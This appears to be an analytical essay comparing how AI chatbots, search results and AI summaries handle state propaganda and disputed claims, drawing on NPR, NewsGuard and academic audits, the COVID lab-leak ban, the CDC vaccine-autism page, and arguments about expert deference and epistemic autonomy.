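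NewsGuard typed the 30 questions, all in English, into ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. NPR ran them on Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex and saved the first page of results. It also collected AI summaries from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo (Yandex rarely produced one). In total, they collected 180 chatbot answers, 120 pages of results and 62 summaries, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*.

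NPR judged each AI answer on its opening, its analysis and its conclusion. It called an answer a debunk if all three were right, a complete fail if all three were wrong, and muddled if they were mixed.

Links needed a different test because a results page has no conclusion to check. NPR passed a search if at least one link on the first page was relevant and didn't uncritically repeat the false story. A link counted as relevant even if it only gave background on the people or events involved. This is a generous standard, since a page with nine false articles and one background piece would pass.

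### Chatbots did better than links, and summaries did worse

| | Number tested | Didn't challenge the false story at all | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 180 answers | 12 (6.7%) | About three-quarters |
| Search results | 120 first pages | 18 (15%) | Not measured |
| AI summaries | 62 summaries | A higher rate than search results | More than half, but a lower rate than chatbots |

The chatbots' advantage is clear only for complete fails. Three-quarters of 180 is 135, so besides the 12 complete fails there must have been roughly 33 muddled answers. Counting those as failures would raise the chatbots' failure rate to about 25%, well above the 15% for links, but the two rates wouldn't be comparable because NPR had no muddled category for links. The page with nine false articles would surely belong in one.

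The chatbots did better than search results even though NPR found that they largely cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at similar rates. How they used their sources seems to have mattered more. Asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT warned that the numbers appeared to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Mike Caulfield, who studies digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR about conspiracy theories that only a Turkish source had debunked, which a chatbot could find and summarize for him in English. Readers given only a page of links have to assess and summarize the sources themselves.

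Sources still mattered for at least one chatbot. State-aligned sites appeared more often in Claude's answers when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded.

The three kinds of AI summary differed so much that their combined result isn't very informative. Google's AI Overview debunked the stories most of the time, Bing's summaries usually failed to, and DuckDuckGo's were somewhere in between. Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions, Bing for fewer than half, and DuckDuckGo for a number between the two. Since there were 62 summaries in total, Bing's poor result must come from only 9 to 14 of them.

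### How much can 30 questions show?

Suppose that one chatbot debunked 22 of its 30 false stories, or 73%. If someone repeated the test with 30 similar questions, the score would probably change, just as 30 coin tosses don't always give the same number of heads. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this change, is:

√(0.73 × 0.27 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.08, or 8 percentage points

A 95% interval, calculated with a method suited to small samples, runs from about 56% to 86%, so a chatbot with 22 debunks and one with 26 could easily be equally good.

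Even this interval is too narrow, because the questions come in pairs. A chatbot that recognizes a false story in the neutral question will often recognize it in the leading one too. If it always did, the 30 answers would contain only 15 independent results. Eleven successes out of 15 is also 73%, but the interval would be about 48% to 89%. The right width is probably between the two.

The chatbots' combined failure rate was 8.3 percentage points lower than that of the search results, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 16 points if all 300 results were independent. They weren't, since every tool was tested on the same 15 stories, so the real uncertainty is probably larger and the gap could be close to zero.

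Yandex may also account for much of the gap. It is a Russian search engine in a test partly about Russian propaganda, and it returned more conspiracy pages than its competitors in the 2021 audit by Urman and colleagues. The total of 18 failed pages doesn't show how many came from each engine, but if 12 came from Yandex, the other three engines would have failed on 6 of 90, or 6.7%, the same rate as the chatbots. These results suggest that chatbots did at least about as well as search results on these stories, and possibly much better.

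### When a summary disappears

NPR sent Microsoft the queries on which Bing's summaries had failed, and those queries no longer produce a summary. This counts as removing the summary, because the user can't find its text anywhere on the page. But no outside author has lost anything, and the links are still there, so the user has something to read, unlike someone who gets a bare refusal from a chatbot.

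Users can't easily tell that a summary is missing. Xu and colleagues found the message "An AI Overview is not available for this search" in the code of seven Google results pages, but it was hidden from users.

Withholding a summary probably changes what people read. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) notes that people click fewer links when they get a summary, and Xu and colleagues cite a randomized field experiment in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%. By that figure, removing the summary would raise clicks from 62 to 100, or about 60%. The extra clicks are good for users if the linked pages are sound. But if the summary failed because most of the available pages were false, withholding it sends more people to those pages.

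These repairs also make audits harder to repeat. Google said it had updated some of its responses, and DuckDuckGo said it fixes answers "continuously" when users flag them. If NPR asked the same 30 questions again, the companies would probably score better, even if a slightly different question about the same story still produced a false answer. A follow-up would need to reword the questions to show whether Microsoft had addressed the subject or just blocked the queries it was sent.

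### Were the questions too unusual?

Google objected that the queries were "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use, and that many of the supposed failures gave people useful context and links. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism.

The first objection is right about what the test can't measure. A user's risk of meeting one of these falsehoods is:

chance of asking such a question × chance that the answer fails

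NPR measured only the second part. Most people will never ask about a petition in Taiwan, so its result doesn't mean that search pages mislead 15% of their users. But the rarity of these questions can't explain why Bing's summaries did worse than Google's on the same stories. It is also a weak excuse for a false summary, because Google says it shows summaries only where it has high confidence in their quality. Google showed summaries for 90% of NPR's questions, compared with 64.7% of the trending questions that Xu and colleagues tested.

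For more ordinary searches, the best available evidence is the same study by Xu and colleagues, which split AI Overviews into 98,020 statements and compared them with the cited pages. The pages conflicted with 4.1% of the statements, and the text the researchers could retrieve didn't address another 7.0%. At roughly 13 statements per overview, the 4.1% amounts to about one conflicting statement for every two overviews. Many of these may be small slips, and a statement can conflict with its source and still be true. A list of links has no comparable error rate because it contains few statements of its own.

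Xu and colleagues also found that the sites cited in AI Overviews were more credible on average than the other sites on the first page. Aral and colleagues had found the opposite, using a coarser rating of sites. Either way, more credible sources didn't reliably produce more faithful statements, so an engine that demotes every dubious site can still misreport the sites it cites.

Google's second objection is stronger against NPR's debunk rate than against its comparison with links. The debunk rate treats a muddled answer as a failure even if it includes something useful, such as Meta AI's late caveat about soldiers in France. The comparison with links counts only answers that were wrong on all three points, so an answer with accurate analysis anywhere in its text would not have been counted. NPR also found that AI summaries tended not to give the misleading but helpful answers Google described.

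Google is partly right about the links, because NPR judged each summary separately from the results below it, while a real user sees both. A person could read a false summary, scroll down and find a correction. Few people seem to do that, but the test can't measure how many.

### Data voids and the Pravda network

Other audits report very different failure rates, even when they test similar chatbots on similar propaganda. The sharpest disagreement is over the Pravda network, a large group of websites linked to the Kremlin. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. It argued that Russia was "grooming" language models by flooding the web with false stories so that they would end up in the models' training data or search results.

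A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found that only 5% of chatbot answers supported a false claim. They put 13 questions to each of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, using four separate copies of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 supported a false claim, 34 cited a Pravda site, and only four did both.

| Type of question | Example | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
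|---|---|---|---|
| General claims that the press had widely debunked | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 96 | 0 |
| Questions from NewsGuard's report | Did fighters of the Azov battalion burn an effigy of Trump? | 160 | 14 |
| Specific claims found only in Pravda stories | Does the Pentagon supervise 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia? | 160 | 20 |

Alyukov and colleagues take this pattern as evidence of data voids. Reliable news sites have covered the question of NATO forces in Ukraine at length, so a chatbot that searches for it finds their articles. Hardly any have written about 13 laboratories in Armenia, so the search returns pages from the sites that made up the story. If grooming had worked, the researchers would have expected Pravda links in answers to the general questions too.

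They also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. The methods differ so much that 33% and 5% can't be treated as estimates of the same thing.

The smaller figure has weaknesses of its own. All 34 Pravda citations came from five questions, and Copilot produced 28 of the citations. Gemini never cited Pravda but gave about 14 of the 21 false answers. Those answers may have come from Gemini's training or been made up, and counting links can't show which. A model trained on Pravda's stories could repeat them without citing Pravda. So the study is good evidence that searches pick up Pravda mainly in data voids, but weaker evidence that grooming has failed.

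The two explanations can both be true. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes earlier research suggesting that hostile states deliberately target data voids because searches there return few legitimate sources. Alyukov and colleagues accept that this is possible but doubt that Pravda does it, since its sites mass-translate pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the topic. An article in Lawfare puts more weight on deliberate pollution and describes propaganda outlets as increasingly imitating legitimate media.

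Euronews (2026) reported on a study by the British think tank Demos, which took 50 narratives from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a pro-Russian outlet under EU sanctions. One of the claims was that Ukraine uses the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products. Gemini was among the models that cited the outlet. The study shows that a sanctioned outlet can get into answers, but it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would encounter it, because an audit that starts from a propaganda outlet's own stories will naturally find many voids.

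Fact-checks may help fill voids. Abu-Fadel describes research by Morgan Wack and others in which models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had covered, compared with 76% of the rest. The fact-checks may not explain the whole difference, because fact-checkers tend to choose well-known claims, which other journalists are also likely to have corrected.

Even a correct answer can poorly handle a claim that reliable sources haven't covered. Of the 30 answers in the study by Alyukov and colleagues that cited Pravda without supporting its claim, ten created false balance by presenting the matter as "conflicting reports." Only one identified a Pravda site as a known source of disinformation. An engine that demoted Pravda would still have to tell the user that it had found no reliable reporting on the claim.

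### The same claims in Mandarin

The NPR test was in English, and the chatbots might have done worse in another language. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, July 2026) reports on a NewsGuard audit that tested 11 chatbots on ten false pro-China claims. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. These figures cover neutral and leading questions but not the malicious prompts NewsGuard also tested.

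| Subject of the false claim | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 33% | 38% |
| The West | 15% | 25% |

The subject made more difference than the language. Across both languages, chatbots repeated 35% of the claims about Taiwan and 20% of those about the West. Lin and Blachez think this is because international media give Taiwan's local news little coverage, which leaves Chinese state media to dominate the sources. That is another data void, and switching to English doesn't remove it. (The two Mandarin figures average 31.5%, not 33%, so one of the published numbers may be slightly off.)

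The language of a search can change a chatbot's answer. When asked a neutral question in English about whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Mistral's chatbot replied that there was no credible evidence of one. In Mandarin it said yes, citing the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Mistral told NewsGuard that it blacklists untrustworthy domains, which removes them at the retrieval step, but its chatbot still repeated false claims 38% of the time across the two languages. A blacklist only works against the sites on it, and many people would hesitate to block a country's main news agency completely.

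Results for single chatbots are unreliable here too, because each language had only 20 answers per chatbot. Meta AI's rate rose from 10% in English to 25% in Mandarin, a difference of three false answers (two versus five). Three of the 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT, did worse in English.

Relying on English sources can also cause errors. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 with 2,100 multiple-choice questions about the day's BBC News stories in six languages. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89 to 91% in the other languages. When answering in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. One question came from a BBC Hindi article reporting that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. English sources gave 10 to 12%, and a chatbot accurately repeated the 10%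 figure. The researchers sent all the queries from the United States, which may have pushed the searches towards English pages.

### Questions that contain a mistake

Leading questions tend to produce more false answers than neutral ones. In NewsGuard's test of voice assistants, according to The Decoder, ChatGPT and Gemini each repeated a falsehood in response to 5% of neutral questions, and to 10% and 20% of leading questions, respectively. An audit's overall rate of false answers therefore depends on its mix of questions. Half of NPR's questions were leading, while the 13 questions from Alyukov and colleagues were all neutral.

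Suzgun and colleagues found a much larger effect with small errors. They took questions about real news stories, changed one detail in each, and added "Insufficient information to answer" as a sixth option. One question was what share of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, the White House had started or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation." The article gave 53%, but from a different organization, so 53% was the wrong answer.

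The four chatbots in this part of the study answered 88 to 96% of the ordinary questions correctly, and 19 to 70% of the altered ones. The researchers also checked whether each chatbot noticed the mistake.

| Chatbot | Noticed the mistake | Chose the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

GPT-5 did hardly better than random guessing, which would have scored about 17%. Claude often identified a mistake but still chose a wrong option. In an ordinary conversation, it might have pointed out the mistake, so its score may understate how useful it would be.

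The mistakes here were very different from the one in the NPR test, in which every chatbot rejected the claim that Ukraine had bombed the monastery. Journalists had reported widely on who shelled the monastery, but nobody publishes a fact-check to say that the Heritage Foundation didn't produce a particular number. A person who credits a real statistic to the wrong think tank is also less badly misled than one who blames Ukraine for a Russian attack. The 19% shows the risk of asking careless questions, but it doesn't measure how often GPT-5 would reject propaganda.

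### The same question, asked again

Chance also affects which answer a user gets. *Stochastic lies* (Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues, 2024) reports a test from October 2023 in which four people asked Perplexity, Google's Bard and Bing Chat the same 28 questions about Russia's war in Ukraine. Depending on the chatbot, 27 to 44% of the answers didn't fully match what experts considered correct. Two people using Bing Chat could get answers that differed in accuracy on up to 53% of the questions. One copy of Bard rejected the claim that Ukraine had committed genocide in the Donbas region, while another treated the claim as a realistic possibility.

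Google has since replaced Bard with Gemini, Microsoft has turned Bing Chat into Copilot, and chatbots' answers appear to have become more consistent. In the 2025 study by Alyukov and colleagues, ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok changed their verdict on a false claim only 3 to 4% of the time on average, while Gemini did so 17% of the time. The questions also differed between the studies, so better models may not explain the whole improvement.

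NPR's 180 answers came from six chatbots, which each answered 30 questions once. That is enough for a rough average, but a single false answer doesn't show whether the chatbot would get that question wrong every time or only did so once.

Results can also depend on how researchers access a model. The British fact-checking organization Full Fact tested Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok through their APIs and found misinformation in the answers. After contacting Google, it was told that the claims were "consistently debunked" on the Gemini website. The website may use a different model or extra instructions, or someone may have fixed the answers after the test.

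### Tests that contain only false claims

All 15 of NPR's stories were false, as were NewsGuard's ten pro-China claims. This makes the answers easy to mark, but an engine could get a perfect score by rejecting everything unusual. Without true claims to test, we can't measure how often an engine wrongly rejects them.

Suppose an audit mixed 50 false claims with 50 that sounded just as doubtful but turned out to be true. An engine that rejected all 100 would score 100% on the first group and zero on the second. NPR's test couldn't distinguish that engine from one that had examined the evidence. The audits of propaganda also don't show whether an engine would describe modified gravity fairly, because there is no agreed answer for grading a claim that is still disputed.

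Makhortykh and colleagues ran into this difficulty with a question about how many Russian soldiers had died. They accepted any number from 120,000 to 240,000, a range based on Western media reports and claims by the Ukrainian authorities. The chatbots gave figures between 34,000 and 300,000, and many of their answers counted as wrong. But nobody outside the Russian government knew the true number, and the researchers acknowledged that there was no consensus. An answer that gave several estimates with their sources would have been more informative than any single number in the accepted range.

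## What if the minority claim turns out to be right?

The audits of propaganda tested only false claims, so they can't measure the harm of dismissing a claim that later gains support. The best-known recent example of such a claim is that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Facebook banned one version of it for 107 days in 2021. The ban was probably a mistake, but nobody has shown that the claim is true, even though people often cite the ban as a case of a platform silencing the truth.

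### Facebook's ban

In March 2020, Facebook sorted false claims about COVID-19 by the harm they could do. It removed posts about fake cures, for example, because people who believed them could get hurt. According to Clegg (2020), in *Combating COVID-19 Misinformation Across Our Apps*, fact-checkers reviewed conspiracy theories about the origin of the virus, and Facebook demoted and labelled the ones they rated false instead of removing them.

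Rosen (2020) reported in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* that the company put warnings on about 40 million posts about COVID-19 that month, based on around 4,000 fact-checks. People who saw a warning didn't go on to view the post 95% of the time, though Rosen didn't say how many would have opened it without one.

On February 8, 2021, after consulting health organizations including the WHO, Facebook added the claim that COVID-19 is "man-made or manufactured" to the list of claims it removed. It added the claim that vaccines cause autism the same day, and Facebook's Guy Rosen described all the additions as "debunked." Facebook could also remove groups and accounts that kept sharing them.

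Facebook dropped its ban on posts claiming COVID-19 is man-made on May 26, citing ongoing investigations. Earlier that day, President Biden had ordered US intelligence agencies to redouble their efforts to find the virus's origin, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Facebook ends ban on posts claiming COVID-19 is man-made*. Facebook didn't point to any discovery that the virus was man-made, but the claim was now taken seriously enough to investigate, which made it hard to keep calling it debunked.

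The ban was also narrower than people tend to remember. Read literally, it covered claims that the virus was man-made, but not claims that a laboratory had collected a natural virus from bats and accidentally let it escape. Moderators and classifiers could easily have missed the difference. Facebook's parent company had removed 25 million pieces of COVID-19 content by July 2022, Fortune (2022) reported, but that total doesn't show how many posts were about the virus's origin.

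### What investigators found later

| Assessment | Natural origin | Laboratory accident | Engineered virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence agencies, June 2023 | Five bodies favored it | Two favored it, and two couldn't decide | Almost all judged that the virus was not engineered |
| CIA, January 2025 | Plausible | More likely, with low confidence | Not covered in its brief statement |
| WHO's advisory group, June 2025 | Best supported by the available data | Neither ruled out nor proven | No scientific evidence favoring it |

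The first row comes from a declassified report by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US agencies. ODNI (2023) had no indication that the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory at the center of the claim, held the virus or a close ancestor before the pandemic. The closest known relative was 96.8% similar, and a direct ancestor would have to be more than 99%. But some of the institute's researchers probably hadn't taken adequate safety precautions with similar viruses. A student there also showed in 2017 that a standard technique could modify such viruses without leaving a trace.

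The CIA favored a laboratory origin for COVID-19 based on new analysis rather than new evidence (Fortune, 2025). It still considered a natural origin plausible.

An advisory group of 27 scientists produced WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) without access to original raw data from any source. WHO had asked China for hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets and information about its laboratories, but China hadn't shared them, according to WHO (2025). Members from China, Russia and Cambodia asked not to be listed as authors.

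The US government has since released more documents, but its agencies remain divided over the origin of COVID-19. ODNI's *Document Index* (2026) lists a May 2020 assessment by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research center. According to The Statesman's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified COVID-19 files alleging Fauci shaped virus-origin assessments*, the assessment gave equal weight to natural and laboratory origins.

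Virologists who study the origins of pandemics are much less divided, and most of the evidence they cite points to animals at a Wuhan market. In Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Michael Worobey estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that the virus came from a laboratory and the first cluster of cases appeared at the market by coincidence.

The 1 in 10,000 figure is easy to misread as the chance that the virus came from a laboratory. The two may be close if the records of early cases are a fair sample, but supporters of the laboratory theory doubt that the records are. Suppose someone starts out thinking the two origins equally likely, and sees a 5% chance (an invented figure) that the records would show cases clustered around the market wherever the outbreak began, perhaps because doctors looked hardest for cases there. The chance of seeing the cluster is then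 about 0.05 if the virus came from a laboratory, and at most 1 if it came from the market. The probability of a laboratory origin is therefore at least 0.05 ÷ 1.05, or nearly 5%, which is hundreds of times higher than 1 in 10,000.

People can accept the same studies and reach very different conclusions, depending on how much they trust the records. ODNI likewise attributed the agencies' disagreement largely to how they weighed intelligence reports, scientific papers and the gaps in both.

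### Wrongly suppressed or shown true?

Whether Facebook was right to ban the claim depends on what people knew in February 2021, not on what actually happened in Wuhan. Facebook said it was removing debunked claims, but nobody had debunked a laboratory origin. The ban therefore failed the company's own test, and it would still have failed if investigators had found an infected animal the following week. The idea that the virus was engineered has become less plausible since then, so Facebook may well have removed a false claim without good enough grounds.

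An answer engine should also keep the two questions separate. Facebook banned the laboratory-origin claim and later lifted the ban, but an answer that offered this as support for the claim would be misleading, because it is only evidence about Facebook.

The discovery that bacteria cause stomach ulcers shows what it takes to prove a minority claim right. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed ulcers on acid and stress, and many thought bacteria couldn't survive in the stomach. Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, kept finding curved bacteria in stomach tissue samples. In 1984, he and a younger doctor, Barry Marshall, reported in *The Lancet* that almost all the ulcer patients they had examined had these bacteria. The finding didn't show that the bacteria caused the ulcers, since ulcers might have made it easier for bacteria to grow. Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria and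 got an inflamed stomach, but no ulcer.

A trial that Marshall, Warren and colleagues published in 1988 was more convincing. Healed ulcers came back within a year in 84% of patients who still had the bacteria and 21% of those who had got rid of them. An expert panel at the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics in 1994, and Marshall and Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

When two Australian doctors proposed that bacteria cause ulcers, their colleagues resisted the idea, but a leading medical journal published it, so this is a case of slow acceptance more than suppression. A good answer in 1985 would have been something like "Most doctors blame acid. Two Australian doctors have found bacteria in nearly all their ulcer patients, but nobody knows yet whether killing the bacteria cures ulcers." That answer would have been accurate at the time, and its readers wouldn't have been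 surprised when the two doctors turned out to be right.

The claim that vaccines cause autism started in a similar way. Andrew Wakefield, a British doctor, published his 1998 study in the same journal. It covered just twelve children (Scott, 2025, *The CDC Rewrites Its Guidance on Vaccines and Autism*). In both cases, an engine that had only the first papers would have found doctors with a small group of patients and a surprising idea. It could not have detected the fraud in Wakefield's study. Later research distinguished the two claims. More than 40 high-quality studies of over 5.6 million people in seven countries have found no link between vaccines and autism, according to an American Academy of Pediatrics statement in Guts and Growth's *CDC Website Changed to Include False Claims About Autism and Vaccines* (2025).

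### When an official source departs from the evidence

Until November 2025, an engine that relied on the CDC for information about vaccines and autism would have given the right answer. The agency's page now says the statement that vaccines don't cause autism is "not an evidence-based claim" because studies haven't ruled out that infant vaccines cause it (Drug Topics, *CDC Updates Web Page*, 2025).

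A study can't prove that vaccines have no effect at all on autism risk. It can only limit how large the effect might be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers estimate vaccinated children have between 0.95 and 1.05 times the autism risk of unvaccinated children. That would rule out a doubling of the risk but not a 2% increase. If we required proof of zero effect before saying that vaccines don't cause autism, we also couldn't say that they don't cause broken legs.

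A health department spokesman defended the change in an email quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2025), saying that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link. This complaint would be serious if the studies were good, but according to The Atlanta Voice, the page plays down one study's overall conclusion and focuses on details in a supplementary table. That is a risky way to read research, because if a table has 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

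The CDC page could also mislead answer engines. Its main heading still reads "Vaccines do not cause Autism," with an asterisk leading to a footnote, but the text below casts doubt on the heading. An engine that retrieved only part of the page could report either position and cite the CDC for it.

Little public evidence shows how answer engines have used the new page. The government's own chatbot, America.gov, is the most exposed to it. Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice* reports that chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer in the February 2025 test that pushed them towards bad medical advice, but that test took place nine months before the change. A new audit could ask engines about vaccines and autism, record which ones cite the page, and check whether they repeat its position, contradict it or just list it as a source.

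Developers' own tests could conflict with the CDC page. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a tool for grading chatbots' answers. In one example, a user asks how vaccines cause autism, and a reply that calls the science "complex and still debated" fails because it goes along with the user's mistake. An engine that faithfully summarized the CDC page could fail for the same reason.

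Ranking by authority works when a source's reputation is a good guide to its accuracy. But an official can change a page in an afternoon, even on a site whose reputation took decades to build. The links and citations that made the CDC's website look reliable were still there the day after such a change. Downranking the whole site would be a poor fix because it would also bury sound pages on subjects such as food poisoning.

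US government websites now show that official sources can err in opposite directions. The CDC expresses doubt where the evidence is strong. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) overstates weak evidence by calling a laboratory leak the "true origins" of COVID-19, although the CIA has low confidence in it. An answer engine that simply trusted government pages would repeat both errors.

Such mistakes now reach more people, at least in searches about COVID-19. Aral and colleagues found that AI answered 1% of COVID-19 search queries in 2024 and over 66% in 2025.

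One remedy is to judge pages individually and compare independent sources. History of Vaccines did something like this by hand when it updated *Why Have Vaccines Been Ruled Out as a Cause of Autism?* with other authoritative sources within days of the CDC's change. The public seems to make similar adjustments. In a November 2025 survey of 1,006 US adults, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that people were more likely to accept vaccine safety guidance from the American Medical Association than from the CDC. But public trust doesn't measure accuracy, so an engine still has to examine the reasons each body gives, as Anthropic's rules for Claude allow.

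### Working out the cost of errors

A simple calculation shows when it makes sense to suppress a doubtful claim. Let p be the chance that the claim is true, A the harm of spreading it if it is false, and S the harm of suppressing it if it is true. The expected costs are:

suppression = p × S

repetition without qualification = (1 − p) × A

An evidence-weighted answer can go wrong either way. Some people will believe a false claim after reading about it, and others will dismiss a true one. If the answer leaves a share r of each harm, its cost is:

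evidence-weighted answer = r × [pS + (1 − p)A]

The next table uses A = 1, S = 9 and r = 0.2. All these numbers are assumptions.

| Chance that the claim is true | Suppression | Unqualified repetition | Evidence-weighted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.009 | 0.999 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| 40% | 3.60 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

If the minority claim has a 5% chance of being true, the evidence-weighted answer has the lowest expected loss. With these numbers, this holds for any probability between about 2.7% and 31%.

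In the bottom row, stating a claim as fact seems to be the best choice even when the claim is more likely false than true. This is a flaw in the model, which keeps r at one-fifth regardless of the evidence. If an answer gave a claim a 40% chance of being true, people would know to take the claim seriously, so the answer should prevent far more than four-fifths of the harm of suppressing it.

The result also depends heavily on S. If suppressing a true claim were only as harmful as spreading a false one (S = 1), the harm at p = 5% would be 0.05 for suppression and 0.20 for the evidence-weighted answer. People who disagree about a ban may be assuming different values of S.

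For a claim that is almost certainly false, such as the one about vaccines and autism, the top row appears to favor suppression by a wide margin. But the model assumes that even a good rebuttal causes some people to believe a claim they otherwise wouldn't have. Many people who ask about the claim have already heard it. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty* (2025) reports that 63% of US adults had heard that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, and that most people were uncertain whether it was true. A good answer might resolve the uncertainty that silence would leave in place.

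To allow for this, the share of A that remains can differ from the share of S. Suppose the rebuttal reduces existing false belief enough to prevent a tenth of A, so that the remaining share is −0.1. The cost at p = 0.1% is then:

0.2 × 0.009 − 0.1 × 0.999 ≈ −0.10

A negative cost means that people are better off than if the engine had said nothing. The evidence-weighted answer would do better than suppression even if it left false belief unchanged, leaving less than about 0.7% of A. Whether AI rebuttals reduce false belief is therefore crucial, and experiments such as those in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) address this question.

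Researchers could estimate the remaining shares by showing people different answers and measuring what they believe. The experiments would need to include surprising claims that are true, because S can't be measured with false ones. They could also provide part of A. The survey in CIDRAP's *Words matter* suggests that the CDC's new wording can undermine trust in vaccines, but researchers would still have to estimate how many more children go unvaccinated as a result, and how many of them fall ill.

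Experiments on readers can't measure p, but historians could estimate it by taking a random sample of the claims that experts rejected in, say, 1980 and counting how many of them are accepted now. The sample has to be random because people remember the claim that bacteria cause ulcers and forget the hundreds of ideas that were never accepted. S is harder to estimate. For ulcers, someone could work out roughly how many patients had avoidable relapses for each year of delay. For COVID-19, S might include weaker laboratory safety rules and a worse investigation, which nobody has a good way to quantify.

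### Protecting dissent or deferring to experts

John Stuart Mill made the classic case for hearing minority opinions in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that a silenced opinion may be true, and that anyone who silences it because they are sure it is false is claiming to be infallible. The opinion may also be partly true. Even if it is completely false, people who never hear the correct view challenged will hold that view as a prejudice, without understanding the reasons for it. A parent who has only ever read that vaccines are safe may have no reply when a friend brings up the retracted 1998 study in *The Lancet* that suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism.

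Mill was writing about governments and public opinion, though, and an engine that leaves a fringe theory out of an 83-word answer doesn't stop anyone from publishing it. Readers also don't have time to weigh every bad idea. These objections are fair when the web offers thousands of competing voices, but they are weaker when a few companies write answers for more than a billion people, because one company's mistake can reach most of the people who ask.

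Mill also thought people should hear an opinion from those who believe it, not just in their opponents' summary. An answer engine can't really meet this demand. It can link to the best statement of the minority view, but few people click on links.

In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), the philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann accept that some dissent from science is harmful, as when companies pay for doubt about their products, but they argue that nobody has found a reliable test for identifying it. Bad motives are hard to prove, and a person with bad motives can still be right. Breaking the usual rules of research isn't a safe test either, because scientists disagree about the rules. Silencing or discrediting harmful dissenters will therefore affect useful ones too, and may make the public trust scientists less. De Melo-Martín and Intemann would rather scientists and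 institutions work on earning trust.

A critic could rightly answer that some cases, such as Wakefield's study, are clear without a general test. But that is a reason to reject the study, which an engine can do without judging the motives of everyone who believes it. De Melo-Martín and Intemann's argument is a reason not to refuse to discuss a claim or demote everyone who makes it, but a much weaker reason not to tell people that the evidence is poor.

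People have reason to defer to experts because hardly anyone can read 40 vaccine studies and judge their methods. A person who follows the consensus will be right far more often than one who picks dissenters by instinct. For example, if 101 experts each have a 60% chance of being right and reach their views independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time.

But if all 101 copy their view from one agency, the majority is right only as often as the agency is, 60% of the time. An engine that finds 50 pages repeating the CDC has found one source. Pressure on dissenters also makes a majority less reliable. The US intelligence files released in June 2026 include complaints that officials marginalized people with dissenting views on COVID-19's origin and set back their careers, according to The Statesman. These are allegations, and some are now with an inspector general. If they are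 true, a count of which agencies favored which origin is weaker evidence than it seems.

Experts can also agree about something they haven't tested. In 1983, nearly all experts would have said that acid caused ulcers, but hardly any had checked whether killing stomach bacteria cured them. An engine that deferred to the experts would have been wrong, though it could have avoided misleading anyone by adding that nobody had tested this in a trial.

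## Which treatments respect the user's epistemic autonomy?

In 1983, hardly anyone had tested whether bacteria cause ulcers. A patient who knew this could still have trusted the doctors who blamed acid, while holding the belief tentatively and watching for new findings. That kind of control over one's own beliefs is roughly what philosophers mean by epistemic autonomy.

### Autonomy doesn't mean relying on no one

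Nobody can live by the simplest account of epistemic autonomy, which is self-reliance, or believing only what you have checked yourself. In 1985, the philosopher John Hardwig pointed to a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. If even they had to take each other's word, it makes little sense to ask a parent to verify vaccine trials personally.

Many philosophers treat epistemic autonomy as something like self-government. An autonomous person can trust others, but has some reason to trust them on a particular subject and can withdraw that trust. For example, someone who follows a doctor's advice because the doctor is qualified, and would get a second opinion if the treatment failed, is thinking autonomously. Believing the first thing one reads is not autonomous, even if it happens to be true.

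Relying on an answer engine doesn't in itself reduce a person's autonomy, but a fluent answer is easy to accept without evaluating it. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a language model's output can look just like a human judgment even though the process behind it isn't judgment, and that people may therefore skip their own evaluation. Philosophers can dispute that description of the models, but readers may skip the evaluation either way.

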